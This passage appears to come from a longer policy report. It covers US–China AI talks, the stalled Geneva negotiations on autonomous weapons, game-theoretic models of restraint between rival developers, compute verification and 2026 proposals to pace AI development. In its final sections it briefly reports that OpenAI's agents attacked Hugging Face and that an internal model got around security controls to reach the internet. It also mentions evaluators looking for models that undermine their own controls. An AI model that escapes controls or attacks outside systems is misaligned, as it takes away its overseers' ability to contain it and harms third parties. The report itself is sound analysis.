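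Orders may also be low because Chinese companies can rent better chips in other countries. On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted those rentals too. If H200 orders now rise, Chinese companies were probably using foreign data centres instead of buying H200s. If orders stay low, Chinese chips have become good enough for many purposes. China's Commerce Ministry has threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

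The administration is divided over selling chips to China, though both sides can say they want America to win. KJZZ describes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as in favour of the sales and Bessent as more hawkish.

### Is there a race?

In 2018 Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, two Cambridge researchers, warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* that talk of a race could do harm even if no race existed. Such talk makes cutting corners on safety seem necessary and makes it harder to discuss what the technology is for. It can also start a race, because a government that hears its rival talk about winning has a reason to speed up.

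Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that there was little evidence that the Chinese government was trying to reach superintelligence first. Chinese policy has concentrated more on using AI throughout the economy. The "AI Plus" plan of August 2025, for example, set targets for how widely people and businesses should adopt AI, but none for building superintelligence.

This is good evidence about published policy, but secret programmes don't appear in published plans. Some Chinese companies also have ambitions that the government's plans leave out. DeepSeek's founder has described AGI as the company's goal, and Alibaba's chief executive spoke in September 2025 about building superintelligence. The government could also adopt that goal within weeks, while the United States would need years to build data centres in response, so keeping a lead is partly a precaution against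 such a change.

The "missile gap" of the late 1950s is a well-known case of a country misjudging a race. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, American intelligence estimates allowed for several hundred Soviet intercontinental missiles within a few years. The US Air Force, which wanted more missiles of its own, gave the highest figures. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960. By September 1961 satellite photographs had helped reduce the official estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, and the true number was probably four. The United States was well ahead but still went on to build a thousand Minuteman missiles.

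Governments have also underestimated their rivals. In 1949 the CIA thought that the Soviet Union would most probably have an atomic bomb by mid-1953, but the first Soviet test took place in August 1949. Together, the two cases are a reason to measure a rival's progress carefully and to distrust estimates from anyone who would gain from a high one. Measuring progress is easier with AI models than it was with missiles, because American researchers can download China's best open models and test them. Those tests don't show what the Chinese government intends, which is what Ó hÉigeartaigh and his critics disagree about.

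### The US–China dialogue

The two governments have begun to discuss the risks of AI. After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, China's foreign ministry confirmed that the two countries would hold a formal dialogue, the South China Morning Post reported. They had held the first round by the time Xi Jinping visited Washington in September. Roytburg (2026) noted in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails at the time.

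At the September summit, the United States and China agreed to keep talking and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said they would resume by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reported that China's foreign ministry described a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and said it respected the American wording.

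The planned US-China channel for AI incidents depends on domestic reporting rules. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, explained in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would also need to agree on which incidents to pass on. In the United States, these reporting duties for frontier developers exist mainly in state laws, including the ones companies have fought by citing competition with China.

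On 10 November, Bessent said the two sides also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control of them, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed on human involvement in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the same interview he said that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", a much narrower limit. Neither version appeared in a written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it. The understanding is broader but less formal than the November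 2024 agreement between President Biden and Xi that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

Trump also announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ reported that he gave no details. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, had said after the September summit that its modest results might be close to the most the relationship allows. He thinks cooperation is harder because China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up.

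Nothing the two governments have announced limits how fast either develops AI, so the talks don't refute the claim that China would keep going. But they make it harder for the White House to argue that any AI rule would let China win the race, because it now says it wants some rules for both countries. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

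## Why autonomous weapons have no treaty

Two days after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen and discussed human control of military AI, a conference in Geneva ended without an agreement to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. About 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the conference could act only by consensus, and the United States, Russia and Israel were opposed. Companies that build such weapons gain from the lack of a treaty, but the governments' positions are much better documented than the companies' role.

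### A veto for every member

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), adopted in 1980, restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike soldiers and civilians alike. It has 128 parties. Most of its rules are in separate protocols on particular weapons, such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, and each country chooses which protocols to join.

The parties decide by consensus. The Los Angeles Times article *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) explains that any single country can therefore block an agreement, and that any that does pass tends to be the minimum everyone will accept.

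A government may want to block a protocol it could simply decline to join, because a protocol can also affect countries that stay out. Voters may turn against the weapon, and allies that have joined may refuse to help use it. India told a preparatory meeting in September 2026 that governments should avoid the "stigmatization" of emerging technologies, according to the United Nations transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

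The need for consensus also weakens a text long before the final decision. A group of government experts met for 30 days over three years to draft elements of a possible instrument. On 4 September, the last day, Le Poidevin reported for Reuters that American and Russian opposition had put even this non-binding text in doubt. The group adopted it that day but dropped earlier passages on making the weapons predictable and their actions traceable. Austria complained that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute. The text kept an agreed description of the weapons and a requirement for "control and human judgment".

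Governments can start negotiations without consensus. Under Article 8 of the convention, any party can propose a new protocol, and the UN must call a conference if a majority agrees. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, puts that majority at 65 parties, and its *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) counts 66 that were ready to negotiate from the experts' text. But some of the 66 may not want to go ahead despite American and Russian objections.

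Article 8 also requires the conference to adopt any protocol "in the same manner as this Convention", according to the English text in the Gesetzblatt der DDR (1984), East Germany's official gazette. Governments adopted the convention by consensus, so opponents could still claim a veto when a protocol came up for adoption.

### The conference of November 2026

Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the conference start negotiating a treaty. Khaama Press, citing Reuters, reported that about 100 countries supported binding rules. Stop Killer Robots had earlier counted 130 that backed a treaty in principle. The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’* reports that 163 countries voted in October for a UN resolution calling for negotiations. Voting for that resolution is a weaker commitment than supporting binding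 rules.

The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against the October resolution, and China abstained. Three countries opposed an earlier resolution in December 2024, and the United States was not one of them, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025). That resolution only set up a meeting, so the American vote in 2026 may reflect the newer resolution's stronger wording rather than a change of policy.

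Russia obstructed the conference mainly through procedure. On the opening day, 16 November, it blocked the agenda because it objected to the role of observers, including the European Union and campaign groups, in the debate. IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules* reports that Russia wanted observers to speak only at the end of the session and that no other country supported the demand.

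Russia had given its reasons in the opening session of the September meeting. Its delegate complained that observers had made "politicized" accusations against member states, and argued that the rules gave observers no automatic right to speak, according to the United Nations' transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* (2026). Campaigners suspected that Russia wanted to avoid criticism of its alleged use of autonomous weapons in Ukraine. Anews reported that procedural disagreements also prevented the conference from reviewing how countries apply the existing rules.

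The United States objected to a binding text and proposed a five-year process leading to a non-binding instrument, while the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and campaign groups wanted binding rules within one year. Diplomats told *The Guardian* that the American delegates, unlike the Russians, had looked for wording that everyone could accept, according to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*. But Russia also opposed new restrictions, so settling the dispute over observers would not have produced a treaty.

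The positions of some other military powers are less clear. NPR reported that France and Germany were calling for a strict timetable for binding rules, while *The Guardian* reported that they preferred a non-binding agreement. In September France had said that the experts' next mandate could be to negotiate, but that it would work with countries that disagreed. Germany had asked only for a "meaningful instrument".

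On 21 November, the conference agreed to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate". According to Anews, the experts will meet in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend whether the instrument should be binding. They must work by consensus, so the same governments can block a binding text again.

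The previous review conference, in 2021, had also told experts to "elaborate" possible measures, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021). The new mandate is stronger mainly because it calls for an instrument and sets a date.

### The objections and the replies

Governments that oppose a treaty say existing law is enough. International humanitarian law, the law of war, already prohibits attacks on civilians and attacks that would cause them excessive harm, whatever the weapon. The United States wrote in a 2024 submission to the United Nations that this law provides the framework and governments should spell out how it applies. Russia said in September 2026 that it saw no convincing argument for additional restrictions, and that each state should choose its own methods of human control.

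The ICRC, whose job includes promoting the law of war, agrees that the law applies to autonomous weapons. But *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (ICRC, 2026) concludes that the law "does not provide all the answers", because the person who launches such a weapon may not know what it will strike, or when and where. For example, a commander must judge whether an attack would harm civilians excessively, but the law doesn't limit how long before the strike the commander may make that judgment, or how large an area the weapon may then search. The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly, and to limit what the rest may target, where, and for how long.

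Autonomy might also protect civilians. In *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2020), a statement to the Geneva talks, the United States said the technology could help armies comply with the law. The ICRC replies that the most technologically advanced recent wars have brought widespread devastation instead of better outcomes for civilians. This is a good reason to be wary of suppliers' promises, but it doesn't settle whether autonomy would protect civilians. Those wars might have been even worse with less accurate weapons, or armies might have used the extra accuracy to attack more targets.

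The objection about definitions is now much weaker. Breaking Defense (2023) quoted a State Department spokesperson as saying that negotiations were likely to fail while countries understood the subject so differently. By December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's draft *Rolling text* (2025) covered weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. The ICRC (2026) called the version before the final session workable. In September 2026 the experts agreed on a description, which the American delegate praised as an advance that had "long eluded us".

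The description is so broad that it probably covers the American Phalanx gun, which has been able to shoot down missiles automatically since the 1980s. A treaty could regulate such defences and ban only the most dangerous weapons, but countries would still have to agree on which weapons to ban.

Compliance is much harder to check for autonomous weapons than for missiles. An inspector can count missiles, but two identical drones may differ only in whether their software requires an operator to approve each strike, and an update could remove that step in minutes. Records of each attack would help if the army that keeps them is honest and willing to share them. The passages on traceability that the experts dropped could have supported a rule requiring such records. Investigators who recover a crashed drone may be able to find out what it could recognise, but they may not be able to tell whether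 an operator approved its last attack.

The military value of autonomous weapons makes cheating on a ban more tempting. Jamming cuts the link between a drone and its operator, so a drone that can finish an attack alone is especially valuable at the front. An army that gives up such a weapon while its enemy secretly keeps it could lose battles and soldiers.

Treaty supporters can reply that the ICRC's proposal would still allow autonomous defences against missiles and drones, so a country that complied would not be defenceless. A ban could also make the weapons harder for armed groups to buy, even if some governments cheated. Neither reply removes the incentive to cheat. But if cheating is the real worry, the sensible response is to ask for better verification. The United States instead proposed a non-binding text, which would be even easier to ignore.

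### What suppliers have said and done

Several companies have supported restrictions. Clearpath Robotics, a Canadian firm with military customers, promised in 2014 not to build lethal autonomous weapons and backed a ban. In 2017, 116 founders of robotics and AI companies, including Elon Musk, signed a letter asking the CCW's members to protect people from these weapons, though it did not specify what a treaty should prohibit. Patrice Caine, chief executive of the French arms maker Thales, called for international rules in 2019 and said his company would not give machines the autonomy to kill.

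In 2022 Boston Dynamics and five other robot makers pledged not to arm their general-purpose robots. They added that they did not object to the existing technologies governments use to defend themselves, so the pledge was not a call for a treaty. It also cost them little, because a firm whose robots inspect factories loses few sales by refusing to arm them and could lose customers if people associated its robots with killing. Thales had more to lose because armed forces are among its main customers.

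Companies that sell autonomous weapons tend to defend them. Palmer Luckey, Anduril's founder, has argued that there is no moral high ground in a landmine that can't tell a school bus from a tank. The American government makes a similar argument about protecting civilians. Anthropic refused to allow Claude to be used for lethal autonomous warfare on the grounds that it was unreliable, which is an objection to current technology and not necessarily to all such weapons.

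Executives from Anduril and Palantir testified to Congress mainly about procurement, so their testimony is not evidence of lobbying against a treaty. In Geneva, Russia and the United States both told the other delegations that existing law applies and that autonomy may have humanitarian benefits. These statements are evidence of state interests, not company pressure. No company spoke in the September debate on autonomous weapons. The only observers who spoke were the ICRC and three other organisations, none of them a supplier.

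A supplier would more naturally lobby its own government in private, so a public debate can't rule out such lobbying. In Russia and Israel, suppliers are also hard to separate from the government, because the state owns several of the largest arms makers.

The American position has changed little with the party in power. According to SpaceWar, an official in the Biden administration preferred a non-binding code of conduct in 2021, and the Trump administration still wanted a non-binding text five years later. Anduril and Palantir grew quickly over that period, but the government had resisted binding rules before most of that growth, which suggests a lasting military interest, though the large established contractors were influential throughout. The simplest explanation is that the governments opposing a treaty wanted to keep the weapons available to their own forces, and suppliers benefited.

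### Blinding lasers and landmines

In October 1995 the CCW's members banned lasers designed to blind people, before any army had used them widely. Sweden had campaigned for a ban since the 1980s, with support from the ICRC and later from Human Rights Watch. The United States resisted at first but changed its policy in September 1995. The US Army then cancelled a rifle-mounted laser that Sanders, a Lockheed Martin company, was preparing to produce.

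The supplier lost an order, but the armies gave up little. The protocol bans only lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness, so they kept the lasers that measure distances and guide bombs. It has no inspection system. The ICRC cites this ban as proof that governments can act before a weapon spreads, but it is a weaker precedent for autonomous weapons because armies already value them and have begun to use them.

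Armies valued anti-personnel landmines, and in May 1996 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed only to tighten restrictions on them, not to ban them. Canada then invited willing governments to negotiate a ban outside the convention, and 122 countries signed one in December 1997. No country had a veto at the final talks in Oslo, because a two-thirds majority could settle disagreements.

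The United States did not sign the mine ban because it failed to get an exception for mines in Korea. Russia, China and India also stayed out. Supporters of the ban argued that armies overestimated what mines achieved, and an ICRC study of 26 conflicts had reached the same conclusion in 1996. Human Rights Watch named 47 American companies that had helped make mines or their parts, and 17 of them, including Motorola, agreed to stop.

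| | Blinding lasers | Landmines | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Supported the ban from September 1995 | Never joined | Opposes binding rules |
| Military value | Low | Disputed | High for drones facing jamming |
| Checking compliance | No inspections | Annual reports, and stockpiles that outsiders can count | Difficult, because software can change quickly |

The landmine treaty requires members to destroy their stockpiles within four years, and they have destroyed more than 55 million mines. Members can also send a fact-finding mission if they suspect a breach. Compliance with a software limit would be harder to see than the destruction of mines.

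Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the Mine Ban Treaty in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. All five border Russia, which has used mines heavily in Ukraine. Ukraine, which is a member, announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty, although a withdrawal can't take effect while the country is at war.

The five countries left because they felt threatened by Russia, which had never joined the treaty and so wasn't bound by it. A treaty on autonomous weapons without Russia, the United States and Israel would have the same weakness. In September, Singapore told the preparatory meeting that a treaty without the most capable states would hardly be effective.

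But about 160 countries remain in the landmine treaty, and it may have influenced some that never joined. The United States used almost no anti-personnel mines in the three decades after the 1991 Gulf War, though it sent some to Ukraine in 2024. An autonomous weapons treaty that opponents couldn't veto might also discourage some uses of these weapons, but it would do little to protect soldiers fighting a country that hadn't joined.

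## Whether rivals can agree to restrain themselves

Some governments at the Geneva talks opposed binding rules on autonomous weapons outright. The failure of those talks is therefore weak evidence that competitors can't be brought to hold back together even when all of them would gain. Game theory supports this claim in some situations but not others, depending largely on how much a competitor could gain by cheating and how soon its rivals would find out.

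### When each side would wait if the other did

In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, each developer would go ahead even if it trusted the other to wait. Trust matters in the stag hunt, also called the assurance game, because each developer would wait if it trusted the other to do the same. The table shows the payoffs for this game, in which going ahead alone earns 2 instead of 4.

| | B holds back | B goes ahead |
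|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **A goes ahead** | 2, 1 | 2, 2 |

Suppose A thinks B will wait with probability p. If A waits, it gets 3 if B also waits and 1 if B goes ahead, an average of 1 + 2p. If A goes ahead, it gets 2. A should therefore wait if p is at least 0.5. But if waiting alone would ruin A, so that it got −5 instead of 1, A should wait only if p is at least 0.875. Two developers who both want joint restraint may still race if neither is at least 87.5 percent sure that the other will wait.

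Trust alone can be enough to get rival developers to restrain themselves in an assurance game, but in a prisoner's dilemma they also need a penalty for cheating or a reason to care about future dealings.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) says the leading developers are in a prisoner's dilemma. Their public statements can't show whether this is right, because a company would like its rivals to slow down whether or not it was in a prisoner's dilemma. Actions that put them at a disadvantage are better evidence. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some work in 2026 although no rival had agreed to do the same, which a company in a one-off prisoner's dilemma would not do. But the pauses were short, and a company willing to wait six weeks may not be willing to wait a year.

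One side may also be ahead of the other. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute that models a leader and a follower. Their choices depend on the gap between them, the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control of AI, and how sure they are that there is anything to win. Depending on these values, both may pause, both may race, or the leader may pause while the follower races to catch up. Both may also prefer to pause but fear being exploited, as in the assurance game.

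According to The New Indian Express, the follower in this model stops sprinting when it comes to see a catastrophe as more damaging, not when it has fewer chips. The newspaper uses this result to criticise Anthropic's Dario Amodei for writing three paragraphs about chip controls and one sentence about sharing incident data with China. The criticism is fair about what a follower wants to do, but a follower with too few chips may be unable to sprint.

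### How repeated dealings can sustain restraint

AI developers make the same kind of choice again and again, so they can respond to what their rivals did last time. Suppose two developers in a prisoner's dilemma agree to hold back, and each will return to racing for good if it discovers that the other has cheated. In each round, a developer gets:

- T if it cheats while the other holds back;
- R if both hold back;
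- P if both race.

A developer gives the next round a weight of δ relative to the present one. This weight is between 0 and 1, and it is lower if the developer is impatient or thinks the race may soon end.

Holding back earns R in every round, which is worth R/(1 − δ) in total. If the other side takes k rounds to discover the cheating, a cheat gets T for k rounds and P from then on. That is worth

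[T(1 − δᵏ) + Pδᵏ]/(1 − δ)

Holding back is at least as good as cheating if R ≥ T(1 − δᵏ) + Pδᵏ, which rearranges to

δᵏ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the right side is 0.5. If a developer discovers cheating after one round, restraint holds when δ is at least 0.5. If discovery takes four rounds, δ must be at least about 0.84.

The sooner the developers expect the race to end, the faster their inspections must discover cheating for the agreement to survive. If a round lasts a month and the race has a 5 percent chance of ending each month, δ is about 0.95, and the agreement survives even if cheating takes 13 months to discover. If the monthly chance is 20 percent, δ is 0.8 and the developers have only three months to discover it.

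The formula shows only that restraint can last. If each developer expects the other to race in every round, racing is the best reply, so permanent racing is stable too. A false accusation could also start a race that neither side wanted. Developers could reduce this danger by racing for only a few rounds after each suspected breach, but a shorter punishment would deter less cheating.

### Races with a decisive winner

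With the same payoffs and a δ of 0.9, joint restraint is worth 30. Cheating that the rival discovers after one round is worth 5 + 0.9 × 10, or 14, so restraint holds easily. But restraint can fail in a race with a decisive winner, because the cheat may win before anyone can punish it.

Now suppose that one round of cheating also brings a 20 percent chance of winning outright, and that victory is worth 100. Cheating is then worth

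5 + 0.9 × (0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 10) = 30.2

This is slightly more than the value of restraint, so the agreement fails. But if the cheating rival thinks its hurried system has a 30 percent chance of being worthless, perhaps because nobody could control it, the prize is worth only 70 on average. The value of cheating then falls to 24.8, and the agreement holds again.

A known end date also undermines cooperation. Nobody can punish cheating in the last round, so both sides race in it. They then have nothing to lose by racing in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Real developers don't know when their race will end, or whether it will, which makes cooperation easier.

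In 2019, Askell and colleagues considered it speculative that AI development would have a definite endpoint. They thought it might instead be a perpetual race, in which companies compete to stay ahead and nobody wins for good. The repeated game describes that kind of race much better than one with a finish. Askell and colleagues also cited research finding that perpetual races tend to leave one company dominant, and that a leader has less reason to trade safety for speed as its lead grows.

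Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reported that by September 2026 Amodei thought AI systems were beginning to help build their successors across the industry, including at Anthropic. A company that expects this process to produce a permanent winner has more reason to cheat on an agreement to restrain itself.

### Conditions that make cooperation easier

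Askell and colleagues name five conditions that help companies cooperate. Each corresponds to a quantity in the games above.

| Condition | Effect in the game | The leading developers in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | Each thinks the other is more likely to hold back | Several founders started their companies because they distrusted a rival |
| Shared upside | Joint restraint is worth more | All would benefit if customers and governments trusted AI more |
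| Low exposure | Holding back alone costs less | Six weeks is affordable, but a year may not be |
| Low advantage | Cheating earns less | Doubtful if AI will soon automate AI research |
| Shared downside | Joint racing is worth less | More visible since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face |

Developers can reduce the risk from a rival cheating by agreeing to small steps. If they start by agreeing to delay one training run each by two weeks, a developer whose rival cheats loses only two weeks and learns that the rival broke the agreement.

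A few developers can also reach an agreement more easily than many can. If each party has an independent 90 percent chance of keeping its word, the chance that everyone does is 81 percent with two parties and 59 percent with five. The leading American developers are few enough to negotiate in one room.

Penalties can replace retaliation. In the numerical example, cheating earns 2 more than restraint in a single round. If inspectors have a one-in-four chance of catching a cheat, a fine above 8 makes cheating unprofitable even if the companies never deal with each other again. A fine is also safer than a threat to resume racing, because carrying out that threat would endanger the public as well as the cheat.

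Companies could also agree to a windfall clause, described earlier, in which they promise to donate part of the prize. Bova and colleagues suggest that the clause should bind no one until every competitor has signed, so that no company takes a risk by signing first.

In the earlier example, donating half the prize raised the leader's safety level from 0.2 to 0.36. Under Bova and colleagues' formulas, the leader would take full precautions if the teams promised to donate five-sixths instead. Its expected payoff would be 0.83, up from 0.2 without the clause, and a losing team's would be 0.67, up from 0. The gains are so large because that race was extremely dangerous.

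Making the promise credible is much harder. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a company with an enormous windfall might be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it. OpenAI's history is a mild warning. In 2019 it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with the rest going to its parent non-profit, but it removed the cap when it restructured in 2025.

### Checking chips and data centres

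How quickly cheating is discovered depends on verification. Large training runs are hard to hide completely. A run of 10²⁶ operations would occupy 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 processors for about a month if each sustained 40 percent of its top speed. The processors would draw well over 100 megawatts, and a building large enough to house them would be visible in satellite images.

The New Indian Express doubts Amodei's comparison between a "speed limit" on AI's self-improvement and the SALT agreements of the 1970s. SALT capped missiles, which satellites could count, but satellites can't see what the chips in a data centre are doing. As the newspaper points out, a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks from outside exactly like one where an AI is answering questions about recipes.

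Inspectors would need information from inside the data centre. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that AI chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are working on. Developers would keep records of each training run, and inspectors would check the snapshots against those records.

Checking a random sample of a company's declared chips could be enough to detect a secret run. If the run used 5 percent of those chips, and each check revealed what a chip had been doing, 100 checks would miss the run only 0.6 percent of the time. If it used 1 percent, they would miss it 37 percent of the time. These checks can't find undeclared chips, so inspectors would also need sales records, which are fairly practical to collect because very few companies can make the most advanced chips.

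Even perfect records of computing power wouldn't fully measure progress. If better methods halved the computation needed for a given capability every year, then after two years companies could achieve under a fixed cap what had originally required four times as much computation. Amodei concedes that companies may be able to game limits on inputs.

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI called for a flexible limit on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, which would rise as safeguards improved. It wants to track progress by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted that laboratories calculate perplexity differently. They would need to settle on a common method before they could agree on a limit.

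### Nuclear tests, nerve gas and gene splicing

In November 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union informally stopped testing nuclear weapons. The pause lasted almost three years, until the Soviet Union resumed tests on 1 September 1961. The United States followed two weeks later. Each could quickly detect the other's larger tests, but no treaty required them to stop testing.

In August 1963 the same countries signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests because they couldn't agree on how to check them. The Americans wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviets offered two or three. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout but didn't stop the arms race, and the United States carried out most of its nuclear tests after signing it. France and China never joined and continued testing in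 the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively.

An AI agreement that covered only what inspectors could see might have a similar result. Developers that accepted a cap on very large training runs might put more effort into better methods or many smaller runs. The cap could still be worthwhile if the largest runs are the most dangerous.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, has 193 members, and its inspectors visit both military sites and ordinary chemical plants. By July 2023 members had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes. Members also stopped trading certain chemicals with countries outside the treaty, which gave those countries a reason to join. An AI agreement could similarly restrict trade in advanced chips with countries that stay out.

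Some members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have cheated. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but investigators later found that its air force had used sarin in 2017. The treaty also allows a member to demand a surprise inspection of any site in another member's territory, but no member has ever done so. Still, it is better policed than the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which has no inspectors. The Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons programme after joining that treaty.

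Chemical weapons were fairly easy to give up, because the strongest armies had other weapons they considered more useful. Governments and companies expect far more from advanced AI, so they would gain much more by breaking an agreement.

The pause on gene splicing is the closest precedent for voluntary restraint among researchers. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, because they feared the work might create dangerous new microbes. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter containment for riskier experiments. The next year the US National Institutes of Health turned this approach into rules for the research it funded.

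No laboratory is known to have broken the pause before the Asilomar conference, but it lasted only about seven months and few laboratories could do the experiments. Most of those laboratories depended on public money and published their work, so one that broke the pause would have had trouble benefiting from its results. Genentech, the first company built on the technique, opened in April 1976, after the pause had ended. AI developers, by contrast, have investors to satisfy and can profit from work they never publish. Asilomar is therefore more useful as a model for ending a pause, by matching safeguards to risk, than as evidence that competing companies would observe one.

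### Calls to slow down in 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 people signed it, including senior executives. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories wanted the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary.

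The signers weren't yet asking anyone to slow down. OpenAI endorsed the statement but wrote that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future". In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, published a day later, Mowshowitz named OpenAI and Anthropic as the companies that had endorsed it. Employees of Google DeepMind and Meta had also signed.

Amodei went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger if developers used the time well, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He wanted each developer to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would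 try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

*AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, gives an example of what developers might agree on. If a model showed a particular dangerous ability, such as breaking into computer systems on its own, it would have to pass set safety tests before its developer could train it further or release it. Companies might also limit the computing power they use for training, or the use of AI to improve AI.

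Amodei set out four levels of agreement with authoritarian governments, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. The ban resembles the chemical weapons treaty, since no government has to give up a technology its economy depends on. Limits on AI self-improvement would be much harder to check, and Amodei called them "right on the edge" of what is possible.

The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the essay within two days, but they didn't all mean the same thing by "pacing". Elon Musk thought research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. That would reduce misuse by customers but do little about the risk Amodei had emphasised, because a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one.

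Infobae objected that Anthropic had promised to let outsiders watch it but not to slow down on its own. The objection was fair in September. Anthropic partly answered it in November by delaying its next model without waiting for anyone else, although the delay was only six weeks.

Companies also disagreed about what to limit. In October Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff about three proposals the industry had discussed, according to The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem*, which stressed how hard it would be to get every frontier developer to agree. By the end of November the two companies that had done most to promote the idea were still publishing different plans. UA.News noted that Amodei had asked Congress for a regulator that could block dangerous models, while OpenAI had not specified a role for government or a penalty for breaking the rules.

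### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators were the one part of Amodei's plan that companies could start immediately. He compared them to the bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's staff. The evaluators would have desks, badges, company computers and access similar to that of internal risk assessment teams. Anthropic could remove sensitive information from their reports, but not findings that merely made it look bad. Altman promised that OpenAI would adopt the idea too.

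On 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had made agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, four organisations that study AI systems. Six Apollo Research staff will work inside OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will look for signs that models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors during training, tests and use within the company. Apollo Research may also tell the public about the limits on its work, which makes it harder for OpenAI to claim more scrutiny than it accepted.

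This is a serious step, but it falls short of Altman's pledge. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of partners but argues that they lack employee-level access. Apollo Research itself describes "scoped rules of access". Mowshowitz says Anthropic has not fully kept its promise either, and thinks both companies found broad access expensive and awkward because they have intellectual property to protect.

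The pilot also can't verify a slowdown. Apollo Research will study how models behave, not how much computing power OpenAI uses or how quickly it is developing them. To confirm that a company had paused, an evaluator would need to see every training run, including any the company hadn't mentioned.

Some critics doubt that the evaluators are independent. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* reports that METR, which says it takes no money from AI companies, gets some of its funding from Open Philanthropy. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, works at Anthropic and is married to its president. The magazine also reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator, which gives Accenture a strong reason to keep Anthropic happy. A regulator could reduce the problem by choosing the evaluators and paying them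 from a levy on all developers.

### The pauses and the White House accord

OpenAI paused some of its training after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. In September it stopped training and evaluating most of its capable models, because an internal model had got around security controls and reached the internet. OpenAI said the second pause weakened its competitive position, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*.

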